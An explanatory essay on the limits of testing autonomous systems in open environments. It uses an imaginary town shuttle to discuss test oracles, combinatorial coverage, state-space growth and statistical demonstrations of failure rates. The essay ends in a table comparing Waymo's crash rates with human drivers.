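# Why testing cannot cover open operating environments, and how the remaining uncertainty is handled

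## What testing shows and what makes an environment open

Engineers usually find out whether a machine or program works by testing it. They run it under chosen conditions, compare what it does with what it should do, and fix the faults they find. Testing works well when the conditions of use are few and known beforehand, but less well for a driverless car on public roads or an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on the internet with little supervision. Such systems work in an *open environment*, where nobody can list all the relevant objects, events and conditions in advance.

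An open environment contains more situations than any test programme can cover, so tests alone cannot establish that a system will behave acceptably throughout it. Engineers can reduce some of the uncertainty that testing leaves, and bound, monitor or design around other parts. Some will still remain, and part of that is probably inseparable from the system's ability to act in situations that nobody foresaw.

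An imaginary shuttle bus serves a town of 40,000 people. It drives a four-kilometre loop from the railway station through the market square, past a primary school and up to the hospital, on streets shared with cars, bicycles and pedestrians. Its top speed is 25 km/h (about 15 mph). It has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A neural network, a program that has learned its task from examples, picks out pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in the sensor data, and conventional software then sets the steering and speed. The shuttle carries up to ten passengers, many of them patients or schoolchildren, and has no driver or attendant on board. Staff in a control room can talk to the passengers and order the shuttle to stop, but they cannot steer it.

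### A test and its judge

To test this shuttle, engineers might take it to a closed track, pull a child-sized dummy into its lane when the shuttle is 20 metres away, record what happens, and decide whether the shuttle did the right thing. Every test has an input, a run, and a judgement of the result. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, counts anything that can change the system's behaviour as an input, from a typed command to a sensor reading or a shortage of memory. It also counts anything a tester can observe as part of the result, such as how long the run took or how much power it used.

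A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether a system has passed a test. It may be a formal specification, an older version of the program whose output the new one must match, or a rule that any crash is a failure. If none of these will work, the last resort is a person who judges the result by their sense of what the system should do. Barr and colleagues compare oracles with an ideal one that is always right, which they call the "ground truth", but they concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

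A pass on the track test can be misleading. If the shuttle stops a metre short of the dummy but brakes so hard that a standing passenger would have fallen, an oracle that looks only for collisions still records a pass. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call a pass that the vehicle did not earn a *false acceptance*, and they show how easily one arises. For example, a test vehicle and another car approach a merging point at the same constant speed, and they can collide only when both are within 5 metres of it. If their starting distances from the point differ by more than 10 metres, they miss each other even if the test vehicle's software ignores the other car completely.

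The opposite error, *false rejection*, is to blame the vehicle for a situation it could not have handled. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents that one automatic test generator produced. In 151 of them, the simulated traffic around the vehicle was at fault.

Tests of computer code do no better, although a repair to a program looks much easier to mark than a drive through a town. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, drawn from real repairs to open-source software, that AI developers used to compare their models. A model solves a task if its repair passes a batch of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found material faults in the tests or task descriptions in 59.4% of them.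 One task's hidden tests, for instance, called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so sound repairs without a function of that name failed. The auditors picked tasks that the model had struggled with, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set, but at least 16% of the 500 tasks were faulty.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. Some of their tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass.

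### Dijkstra's remark

Even a perfect oracle can judge only the cases that testers have tried. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the best-known statement of this limit in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, where he said that program testing serves very effectively "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". A shorter version goes back at least to a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, according to the quotation page *Edsger W. Dijkstra*. One failure refutes the claim that a program always works, but a success confirms it only for the case tested.

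Dijkstra illustrated this with the multiplication circuit in his university's computer. It multiplied two 27-bit numbers, so there were 2^54 possible multiplications. At 2^14 a second, trying each one once would take about 30,000 years.

Dijkstra's remark is too strong if taken literally. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a small, finite set of inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all. For example, a calendar function that has to work for any date within 10,000 years of today has a few million possible inputs, which a computer can check quickly. Dijkstra knew of such exceptions and was talking about larger mechanisms that a tester treats as a *black box*, looking only at the inputs and outputs.

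His remedy was to study the mechanism's internal structure, which may allow someone to reason that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. A few tests combined with that reasoning can then show that every case works, which tests alone could not. Engineers constantly rely on arguments of this kind, and the range of cases an argument covers depends on the machine's surroundings as well as on the machine.

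### Closed and open settings

An anti-lock braking system compares the speed of each wheel with the speed of the car. When a wheel is about to lock, the difference passes a threshold, and the controller releases the brake pressure on that wheel until it turns freely again. Road surfaces vary endlessly, but on ice, gravel or wet leaves the controller receives the same few measurements and applies a short rule to them. An engineer who has tested the rule on either side of the threshold and at the ends of the range has good reason to trust it in between.

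A factory similarly limits the conditions around a welding robot to a range small enough to test. A fence keeps people out, a switch on the gate stops the arm when somebody opens it, and the parts arrive in the same position every time.

When a machine operates outside a closed environment, its developers can no longer list everything they need to test. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) give the example of a robot that parks cars. Customers may reasonably ask whether it will notice a child left in the back seat or a pet asleep under a parked vehicle, and what it will do if somebody runs after it shouting. For vehicles on public roads, they add spoken or signalled instructions from the police, badly marked diversions, a rockfall that no emergency crew has reached, and a passenger who urgently wants to get out where there is no safe place to stop. They attribute the unpredictability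 to developers' limited control over the surroundings, new objects and events that appear after the design is finished, and the explosive growth in the number of combinations.

The shuttle would meet most of this sooner or later. On market days, stalls crowd the square and the stallholders wave traffic through by hand. Two people may carry a large mirror across the street, and its reflection appears to the cameras as a stretch of empty road that isn't there.

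An ordinary bus runs through the same open town, but its manufacturer isn't asked to test it against mirrors, because the driver can deal with them. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) identifies the operator's role as the main difference between testing traditional and autonomous systems. In a traditional system, an operator observes the conditions and adjusts the machine to them. Without an operator, the tests must also cover how the system makes those adjustments.

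Most operating environments lie somewhere between fully open and fully closed. The environment of a shuttle that runs only inside a locked depot, for example, is closer to the welding robot's than to a taxi's.

### The vocabulary of coverage

A *scenario* is one course of events and conditions that a system may face. For a vehicle, Li and colleagues write it as a sequence (q₀, s₀), (q₁, s₁), …, (qₙ, sₙ), where qᵢ is the state of the vehicle at step i and sᵢ is the relevant state of its surroundings. The tester chooses where the vehicle starts (q₀) and what happens around it (s₀ to sₙ). The vehicle's software then produces q₁ to qₙ, and the oracle judges the whole sequence.

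Each scenario is a path through the *state space*, the set of all possible combinations of conditions, inputs and internal states for a system. For the shuttle, one point in that space specifies its position and speed, the passengers on board, the light and weather, the position and movement of everyone on the street, and whatever its software has stored from the preceding seconds.

The *operating domain* is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work; the car industry calls it the operational design domain. The shuttle's might be this loop, between six in the morning and ten at night, at up to 25 km/h, without snow or thick fog. This greatly reduces the state space, but it does not list the states that remain, and it can include assumptions that will not hold in a town. For example, in the normal conditions that Li and colleagues describe for testing, all other road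 users obey the traffic rules and there are no temporary construction sites.

*Coverage* is the share of the relevant scenarios, or of combinations of their features, that a set of tests exercises. Repeating a test does not increase coverage, though it shows how much the system's behaviour varies. The Department of Defense warns against confusing coverage with code coverage, which measures how much of a program's source code the tests have run. For example, tests could run every line of the shuttle's conventional software without ever putting a wheelchair in front of the shuttle.

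Nobody can calculate what share of an open environment has been tested, because nobody can list everything that could happen in it. Testers instead report coverage of a model of the environment, such as a table of weather, road layouts and types of road user, and the calculation leaves out anything missing from the table. The US Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) concludes that the normal sequence of tests cannot deal with every situation in which an autonomous system could have to make a decision, and that developers and users need some other reason to trust it in situations unlike those tested.

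The *failure rate* is the probability of failure per use, per hour or per mile under stated conditions. If a shuttle circles an empty car park for a thousand hours and rarely fails, its low failure rate applies only to empty car parks. Li and colleagues call industry's figures for incidents per distance driven potentially superficial because a vehicle can follow another along a motorway for a long way without meeting any difficulty. In their view, what matters is how many conflicts the vehicle met and how they ended.

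### Why learned components make inference harder

Dijkstra's kind of reasoning applies to much of the shuttle. At a constant braking force, for example, the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. If the shuttle stops in 8 metres from 25 km/h, it should stop in about 5 metres from 20 km/h, so nobody needs to test every speed.

The network that detects pedestrians was trained rather than given an engineer's description of what a pedestrian looks like. Training adjusted its internal numbers until its outputs matched a large set of labelled examples, so the patterns it uses depend on those examples as much as on its design. The Department of Defense notes that such a component may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts its outputs, so learning how it performs requires extensive testing of the whole system. Its example is a stop-sign network that reacts to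 a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. If every object of that shade in the tests is a stop sign, the network passes them all but would later stop the vehicle for an umbrella of the same shade.

A correct result on one input is also a poor guide to how a model will behave on similar inputs. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that the strong nonlinearity that lets neural networks fit almost any pattern also lets a slight change in the input change the output a great deal. The largest models have up to trillions of interacting parameters, and engineers cannot find where such jumps lie by reading them.

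Li and colleagues examined whether results from tested cases carry over to untested ones by running eight openly available autopilots through simulated conflicts at junctions, merges and lane changes. Four were modular, with separate components for separate jobs, and four were end-to-end AI systems, in which a learned model handles the whole driving task. Testers commonly assume that a vehicle which passes a hard case will pass an easier one of the same type. This should be true here, because any manoeuvre that is safe when the oncoming car is 30 metres away is also safe when it is 40 metres away. Yet five of the eight autopilots failed an easier case after passing a harder one. All four end-to-end systems were among them, with such failures in 1.7% to 7.3% of the cases in the types of conflict where they occurred. Those percentages are small, but a tester who relied on the assumption would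 skip the easier cases and miss the failures.

In another run, a learned autopilot merged correctly ahead of a car 35 metres from the merging point. When the testers added a second car behind that one, at 45 metres, the autopilot waited for both to pass, although the extra car should have made no difference.

Learning is not the only cause. Apollo, the fifth autopilot to break the rule, is modular, and seven of the eight autopilots braked inconsistently. When Apollo and Autoware, another modular system, began braking at 27.5 metres per second, they needed 26 and 22 metres more to stop, respectively, than they had needed from that same speed when they began braking at 30. Li and colleagues think designers can fix the braking fault by building each manoeuvre from one fixed step-by-step procedure. For end-to-end AI systems, they find it hard to imagine how a designer could guarantee that success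 in hard cases carries over to easy ones.

The openness of the town is a separate difficulty, which would remain even if the problems with the shuttle's learned parts were fixed. Nolte and colleagues therefore want safety engineers to distinguish the two, and Harel and colleagues expect many of the problems they describe to remain even if researchers settled every open question about machine learning. A shuttle that ran only on hand-written rules would still encounter the mirror in the market square, and its programmers would have had to anticipate it.

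## How the number of scenarios outgrows any test programme

Suppose the shuttle's engineers list everything that varies in the open town and try to test every combination. Their list might include the weather, the light, the road surface, the number of standing passengers, the position of the nearest pedestrian and the behaviour of the car ahead. If they stop at 20 factors and allow each one only five values, such as dry, drizzle, heavy rain, light fog and strong wind for the weather, there are 5^20 combinations, or about 95 trillion. In general, k factors with v values each have v^k combinations.

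A simulator that ran a million combinations a second would need three years to get through the shuttle's list. A test track that managed a hundred runs a day would need 2.6 billion years. With 30 factors instead of 20, there would be 9.3 × 10^20 combinations, and the simulator would need about 30 million years. Faster computers don't help much, because a simulator a thousand times as fast could cover only four more factors in the same time. Allowing ten values per factor instead of five would also give the original 20 factors about a million times as many combinations.

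### The premises

These numbers limit what testing can show only if several things are true:

1. Situations differ from one another in many factors, and each factor can take several values.
2. The factors vary more or less independently, so the numbers of values multiply.
3. A test programme can run far fewer tests than there are combinations.
4. The result for one combination tells the testers nothing about any other.

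If all of this holds, testers will never know how the system behaves in most of the situations it could meet.

The factors are only roughly independent. The shuttle won't meet a crowd of schoolchildren at half past nine at night, and heavy rain rarely comes with a low sun. But excluding impossible combinations removes only a proportion of the total, while each new factor multiplies it. If 999 of every 1,000 combinations in the 30-factor list never occurred, the simulator would still need about 30,000 years to run the rest.

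The shuttle's stopping distances show that testers can learn about one case from the result of another, so the premise that they can't is false as stated. Most of the disagreement about the counting argument is over how often testers can carry a result over to untested cases, and for which parts of a system.

### Adding time

A scenario is a course of events, whereas a list of factors describes only one moment. If b different events can happen at each of T steps, there are b^T possible courses.

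Suppose that only three things can happen in any second as the shuttle approaches the primary school: nothing changes, a child steps off the kerb, or a parked car pulls out. Over 20 seconds there are 3^20 possible sequences of events, about 3.5 billion, which the simulator could run in an hour. Over a full minute, about a tenth of a lap of the loop at top speed, there are 3^60, about 4.2 × 10^28, and the simulator would need more than a quadrillion years.

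The number of possible events at each step also grows with the number of road users. If five people near the crossing can each walk on, stop or turn back, there are 3^5 = 243 possibilities every second, compared with three for one person. The problem gets worse when some other road users are also autonomous, because each reacts to the rest. According to *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), recent studies show that tests of a single autonomous vehicle miss critical behaviour that emerges only when several interact. If the town bought a second shuttle, for example, the two might meet at a narrow point in the market square and each wait for the other to go first.

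Testers of ordinary hardware and software avoid some of this growth because one run can count as several tests. If a machine passes a test that takes it through 20 successive states, they assume it would also have passed a test starting from any of those states. Li and colleagues call this property *determinacy*, and the autopilots that braked inconsistently in their tests lacked it. A successful 20-step run of such an autopilot is evidence about only one starting point.

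### How defence testers put the argument

The Department of Defense estimates in its guidebook on autonomous systems that a system "could easily" face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. The guidebook lists ten weather factors, from temperature to sun angle and visibility, and eight terrain factors, such as vegetation, obstacles and the hardness of the surface. It also includes background clutter such as vehicles, wildlife and bystanders, the possible actions of an adversary, and the number and roles of friendly forces. Different quantities, distances and timings of all these count as different inputs too. The estimate is cautious, since the weather and terrain factors alone would have 3.8 trillion combinations at five values each.

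A simulator could run a trillion tests, however. At a million a second it would take 12 days, and the department expects simulation that runs faster than real time to examine trillions of scenarios. Yet the department also calls the number of possible interactions between an autonomous system and the world unmanageably large, which effectively rules out comprehensive testing. Both statements can be true because simulators can run so many scenarios only by simplifying them. Accurate tests, such as full exercises with real equipment, are slow and expensive, so they can cover only a few cases. A simulator that generates a million school crossings a second has to draw the children crudely, and it may reveal little about how the shuttle's cameras will pick out a child in a pale coat against a low sun. The department therefore recommends running many simplified simulations to find the conditions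 that deserve an accurate test.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their count includes the contents of the machine's memory and the courses of action it could take, as well as its current inputs and its mission. They call the result a *state-space explosion* and conclude that nobody could test even a representative sample of the combinations.

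Testers have long dealt with large numbers of conditions through *design of experiments*, a set of statistical methods for choosing a few test conditions from which they can estimate the effects of all the factors. It works well for something like the shuttle's brakes, because stopping distance changes smoothly. An engineer can measure it at a few speeds and passenger loads, on wet and dry roads, then fit a formula to estimate the rest. Sparrow and colleagues also argue that software with feedback loops, parallel processing and trained components responds too irregularly for these methods to guarantee adequate coverage. Li and colleagues later tested autopilots that behaved erratically, which gives this argument some experimental support.

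Sparrow and colleagues exempt decision-making machines with few inputs and simple thresholds, such as anti-lock brakes, from this conclusion. They also think test tools might keep up with some near-term systems that have only minimal autonomy. They expect the state space of cars to grow as manufacturers add sensors and hand more control to software, until exhaustive testing is no longer feasible.

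### The objection that most combinations do not matter

An engineer could object that most of these combinations differ in ways that don't matter. The shuttle should do the same thing whether the parked car beside it is blue or green, and whether the temperature is 12°C or 13°C. Testers call a set of values they expect a system to treat alike an *equivalence class*, and they test one or two values to represent the whole class. The five kinds of weather on the shuttle's list are already equivalence classes, since no two showers are identical.

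There is evidence that test sets contain a lot of repetition. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 330 scenarios from the test generator DoppelTest, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only four of the accidents were distinct. The other 48 repeated them, differing only in objects that did not affect what the vehicle should do.

*Combinatorial testing* takes the objection further. It assumes that a failure usually needs only a few particular values at the same time. For example, a microwave oven might fail only when the power is set to "High" and the time to 20 minutes. Any test with both settings would reveal that failure, whatever the values of the other factors. Testers therefore don't need to cover every combination of all the factors, only every combination of two, three, or however many a failure may need.

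This takes few tests because each one covers many combinations at once. A single test of the shuttle sets all 20 factors and so includes 190 pairs of values. There are 4,750 possible pairs, so 25 tests would be enough if no pair appeared twice. Some repetition is unavoidable, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, suggest allowing two to three times the ideal number, or about 50 to 75 tests for the shuttle. In their example, a device with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10^20 combinations, but one software tool covered every pair in 180 tests.

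Testers call such a set of tests a *covering array*. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a word processor with ten on/off text settings, such as bold and italic. The settings can be combined in 1,024 ways, but 13 tests include every combination of any three settings.

The same rule of thumb gives rough numbers for the shuttle's 20 factors of five values each:

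| Factors combined | Combinations of values to cover | Ideal number of tests | Likely number of tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4,750 | 25 | 50–75 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 125 | 250–375 |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 625 | 1,250–1,875 |
| 5 | 48,450,000 | 3,125 | 6,250–9,375 |
| 6 | 605,625,000 | 15,625 | 31,250–46,875 |

At a hundred runs a day, the test track could cover every combination of values for any four factors in two to three weeks. Extra factors also add few tests, because the size of a covering array grows in proportion to v^t log k, where k is the number of factors, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the number of factors combined. Going from 20 factors to 30 would add only about 14% to the number of tests, while multiplying the full list of combinations by almost ten million.

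### How many factors real failures involve

All this is useful only if failures depend on few factors, so researchers have checked failure records. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a large scientific data system NASA was developing. One factor was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, 93% needed no more than two, and 98% no more than three. Earlier work they review found a similar pattern in other software. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

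NIST has since extended the comparison to thousands of failure reports, and its *Our Research Program* reports that no failure involved more than six interacting variables. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, also from NIST, therefore describes tests of every four-way to six-way combination as "effectively exhaustive", although it adds "within reason!" and says they cannot guarantee finding every defect.

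Kuhn and colleagues estimate in the 2010 guide that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. NASA engineers found that testing every pair in the planning software of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft detected over 80% of two classes of bugs, but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interface.

In the 2004 data, the flaws in medical devices already on sale took no rarer combinations to trigger than the bugs in systems still under development, although one might expect testers to have caught the easier bugs before release.

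So the objection largely holds for ordinary software. Developers of driving systems already use combinatorial testing too, and *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes it as a cornerstone technique for turning general descriptions of traffic into specific test cases.

### Sequences, small changes and learned components

Kuhn and colleagues' result holds only if the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and its variables have a small number of separate values. The shuttle meets neither condition, because traffic is a sequence of events, and distances, speeds and light levels vary continuously. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's guide includes covering arrays for the order of events, but the failure records provide much less evidence about how long a sequence a failure may need than about how many settings it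 involves.

Testers can't try every value of a continuous quantity, so they rely on equivalence classes, which are groups of cases expected to produce the same result. Learned systems don't always behave the same way within a class. Li and colleagues report that autopilots can pass one test and fail another that differs only in the orientation of the whole arrangement on the map, with every vehicle keeping the same relative distance and speed. Any sensible tester would have put both cases in the same class. The Department of Defense likewise says that adequate coverage is harder to achieve when a system is sensitive to small changes in its inputs.

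It is also unclear whether the limit of about six factors applies to a neural network. The limit makes sense for handwritten software because programmers tend to write conditions that involve only a few variables, such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300", so a few particular values are enough to trigger a mistake in one of them. The shuttle's pedestrian detector computes its answer from all the pixels of an image at once, and nothing in its design keeps the number of interacting inputs small. The failure records that NIST studied came mostly from conventional software, so they are weak evidence about such a detector.

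The records are also incomplete in a way that may make the method look more effective than it is. Only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices included enough information to count the conditions that caused the failure. A failure that requires ten conditions at once would be rare and hard to reproduce, so it would be less likely to be explained.

Kuhn thinks the approach can be extended to learned systems. In *Assured Autonomy*, his slides for a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop, he notes that code coverage, the usual standard for testing life-critical software, doesn't work for neural networks. He proposes instead measuring which combinations of inputs the tests contain. He points to vehicle accidents that came from a combination of two or three factors, such as one in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky.

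He also gives an example of how combinations can matter to a trained model. Researchers had 21,151 satellite images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California, and trained a model on each set to decide whether an image contained an aeroplane. The model trained on the southern set did worse on the northern images, but the model trained on the smaller northern set did no worse on the southern ones. To explain this, the researchers described every image by 12 features with three ranges each and compared the pairs of values in the two sets. About 12% of the pairs in the northern set never occurred in the southern set, but only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set, so the model trained on fewer images had seen more of the relevant variety.

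This is encouraging for combinatorial testing, but it is only one pair of data sets, and the explanation came after the result. The white truck accident has the same weakness as evidence. Investigators can reduce almost any accident to two or three factors once they know what happened, but a tester has to identify the factors beforehand.

### Factors that nobody listed

A covering array has one column for each factor on the list. A column for mirrors would have added only a few tests, but the shuttle's engineers didn't think of mirrors. As a result, no array they build will include the two people carrying a mirror across the market square, however many factors it combines.

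Leaving a value out of a test list can hide a failure, just as leaving out a factor can. The Ariane 5 rocket failed on its first flight in 1996 because it flew with a higher horizontal velocity than its predecessor, Ariane 4, and a numerical conversion in its software could not handle the larger value. Kuhn and colleagues count this as a single-factor failure, the simplest kind. But a tester who had taken the range of velocities from Ariane 4's flights would have missed it even after testing every combination on the list, because the list would not have included Ariane 5's higher velocity.

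Coverage scores don't reveal such gaps. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated driving tests is adequate, sorts each simulated drive into categories under six headings, among them the operating domain, the type of interaction and the kind of failure. For each heading, it calculates

coverage = categories that the tests reached ÷ categories that the testers declared.

It does the same for selected pairs of headings and combines the results in a weighted average. A score of 100% means that the tests covered every category and every selected pair. If no category includes large reflective objects, a set of tests with no mirrors can still score 100%.

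People who build and test autonomous systems describe the same difficulty. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021) draws on a review of 45 papers, an eight-person focus group and interviews with five people from industry. One of its examples is a satellite that has to deal with whatever it meets for years, when human intervention would be impractical.

### Which conclusion survives

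Seventy-five tests can include every pair of values on the list, even though they are less than a trillionth of the shuttle's 95 trillion combinations. The share of combinations tested is therefore a poor measure of what testers know about the system, and the counting argument does not show that testing an open environment is hopeless.

No feasible set of tests can show, by itself, that a system will behave acceptably in every scenario an open environment may contain. To conclude that from passed tests, engineers have to assume that their list of factors and values is complete, that the system treats all the values they group into a class alike, and that no failure requires a combination of more factors, or a longer sequence of events, than the tests included.

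These assumptions are safer for some components than for others. Engineers can support the first two for the shuttle's steering software by reading the code and studying the failures of similar programs. They have much less evidence for its pedestrian detector, and the autopilots in Li and colleagues' study show that a system may not treat all cases in a class alike.

More computing power would not solve the separate problem of whether the list is complete. An infinitely fast simulator could run all 95 trillion combinations, and every course of events that follows from each, without producing a mirror that nobody had put into it. Engineers can find missing items in other ways, such as by watching real traffic in the town, but they cannot tell from the tests whether anything is still missing.

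They can also make a more modest claim about how often the shuttle fails in normal use. Supporting it requires a representative sample of drives rather than coverage of every combination, but Sparrow and colleagues doubt that testers of autonomous systems know enough about the conditions of use to draw such a sample.

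## What a run of passed tests proves about failure rates

A pollster can estimate how 50 million people will vote by asking a few thousand of them, picked at random. The accuracy depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on how many voters there are. Testers can similarly watch a random sample of the shuttle's ordinary laps and count the failures, instead of trying to cover its 95 trillion combinations of conditions. Estimating the failure rate this way doesn't require knowing the size of the state space or having the engineers' list of factors. If somebody carries a mirror across the market square on one lap in 5,000, about one sampled lap in 5,000 will include a mirror, whether or not any engineer thought of it.

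This answers the counting argument well, but sampling works much better for common failures than for rare ones, and the failures people care about most are rare.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose the shuttle fails on a fraction p of its laps, and that what happens on one lap has no bearing on the next. It gets through one lap without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n laps in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need a run so long that a shuttle with a failure rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

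(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n must be at least about **3/p** laps.

It therefore takes about 3,000 laps without a failure to show that the shuttle fails on fewer than one lap in a thousand, and about 3 million to show that it fails on fewer than one in a million. If a lap takes 20 minutes with stops, the shuttle completes 48 in its 16-hour day, so the 3,000 laps would take two months and the 3 million would take 171 years.

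The weaker of these claims gives little assurance. At 48 laps a day, one failure per thousand laps means a failure about every three weeks. The town might put up with that if the failure is a needless stop, but not if it is a collision with a child.

The 95% means that a shuttle with a failure rate of p would pass this test no more than one time in twenty, not that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below p. For 99% confidence, engineers need about 4.6/p laps without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4.7/p laps in total for 95% confidence, and after two failures about 6.3/p. These totals assume that nobody repairs the fault. Changing the software makes it a different shuttle, so strictly speaking the engineers have to start counting again.

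### Aircraft software and the billion-hour requirement

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before driverless taxis existed. A common requirement for a critical system on an airliner is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10^-9 per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from any one critical system, and each aircraft has many.

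Software doesn't wear out, but it can still be given a failure rate. Its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, and it fails whenever one reaches a fault, so its failures look random from the outside. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, uses this model to work out how long a test would have to last. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10^10 hours between failures. Testers running a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

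Developers can also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, using formulas that statisticians call *reliability growth models*. Butler and Finelli tried one on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault. For the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

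Littlewood and Strigini explain why repairs give diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the later ones take longer to find and removing them helps less. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad the new one may be.

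Their own calculation starts with an observer who has no opinion about the software. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, this observer should put the chance that it runs for another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run in testing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

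Systems that rarely receive input can be exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, but can be tested on ten inputs a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. A reactor's emergency shutdown system, which rarely has to act, is closer to this case than a flight controller that reads its sensors ten times a second. The shuttle's pedestrian detector, which processes images all day, is more like the flight controller.

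*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### How far a car would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked the same question about cars. Their benchmark was the 2013 record of American human drivers: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles driven. They calculated how many miles autonomous cars would need to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that they match or beat these rates.

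"Driving to Safety" uses the 3/p rule, with p = 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, to get its figure of 275 million miles without a death. This is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during testing. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to see about 96 deaths, because the relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, and (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer, testers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

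| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. The fleet would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. The town's shuttle, at 48 laps a day, would need more than 6,000 years to cover 275 million miles.

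The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same chance of failure and that the human rate is known exactly. Both assumptions make the task look easier than it is. The human death rate, for example, had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so the cars would have to beat a changing rate. However, the largest mileage requirements apply only when the difference between cars and people is small. Showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles, while showing a very large improvement would take far fewer than 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release, and that some uncertainty would remain even with better methods.

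### What driverless fleets have shown since

Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total at the end of March was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet covered about 50 million miles in three months. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would have needed more than two years to drive that far.

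Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of streets in the same areas. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it counts every crash regardless of fault.

| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
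| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

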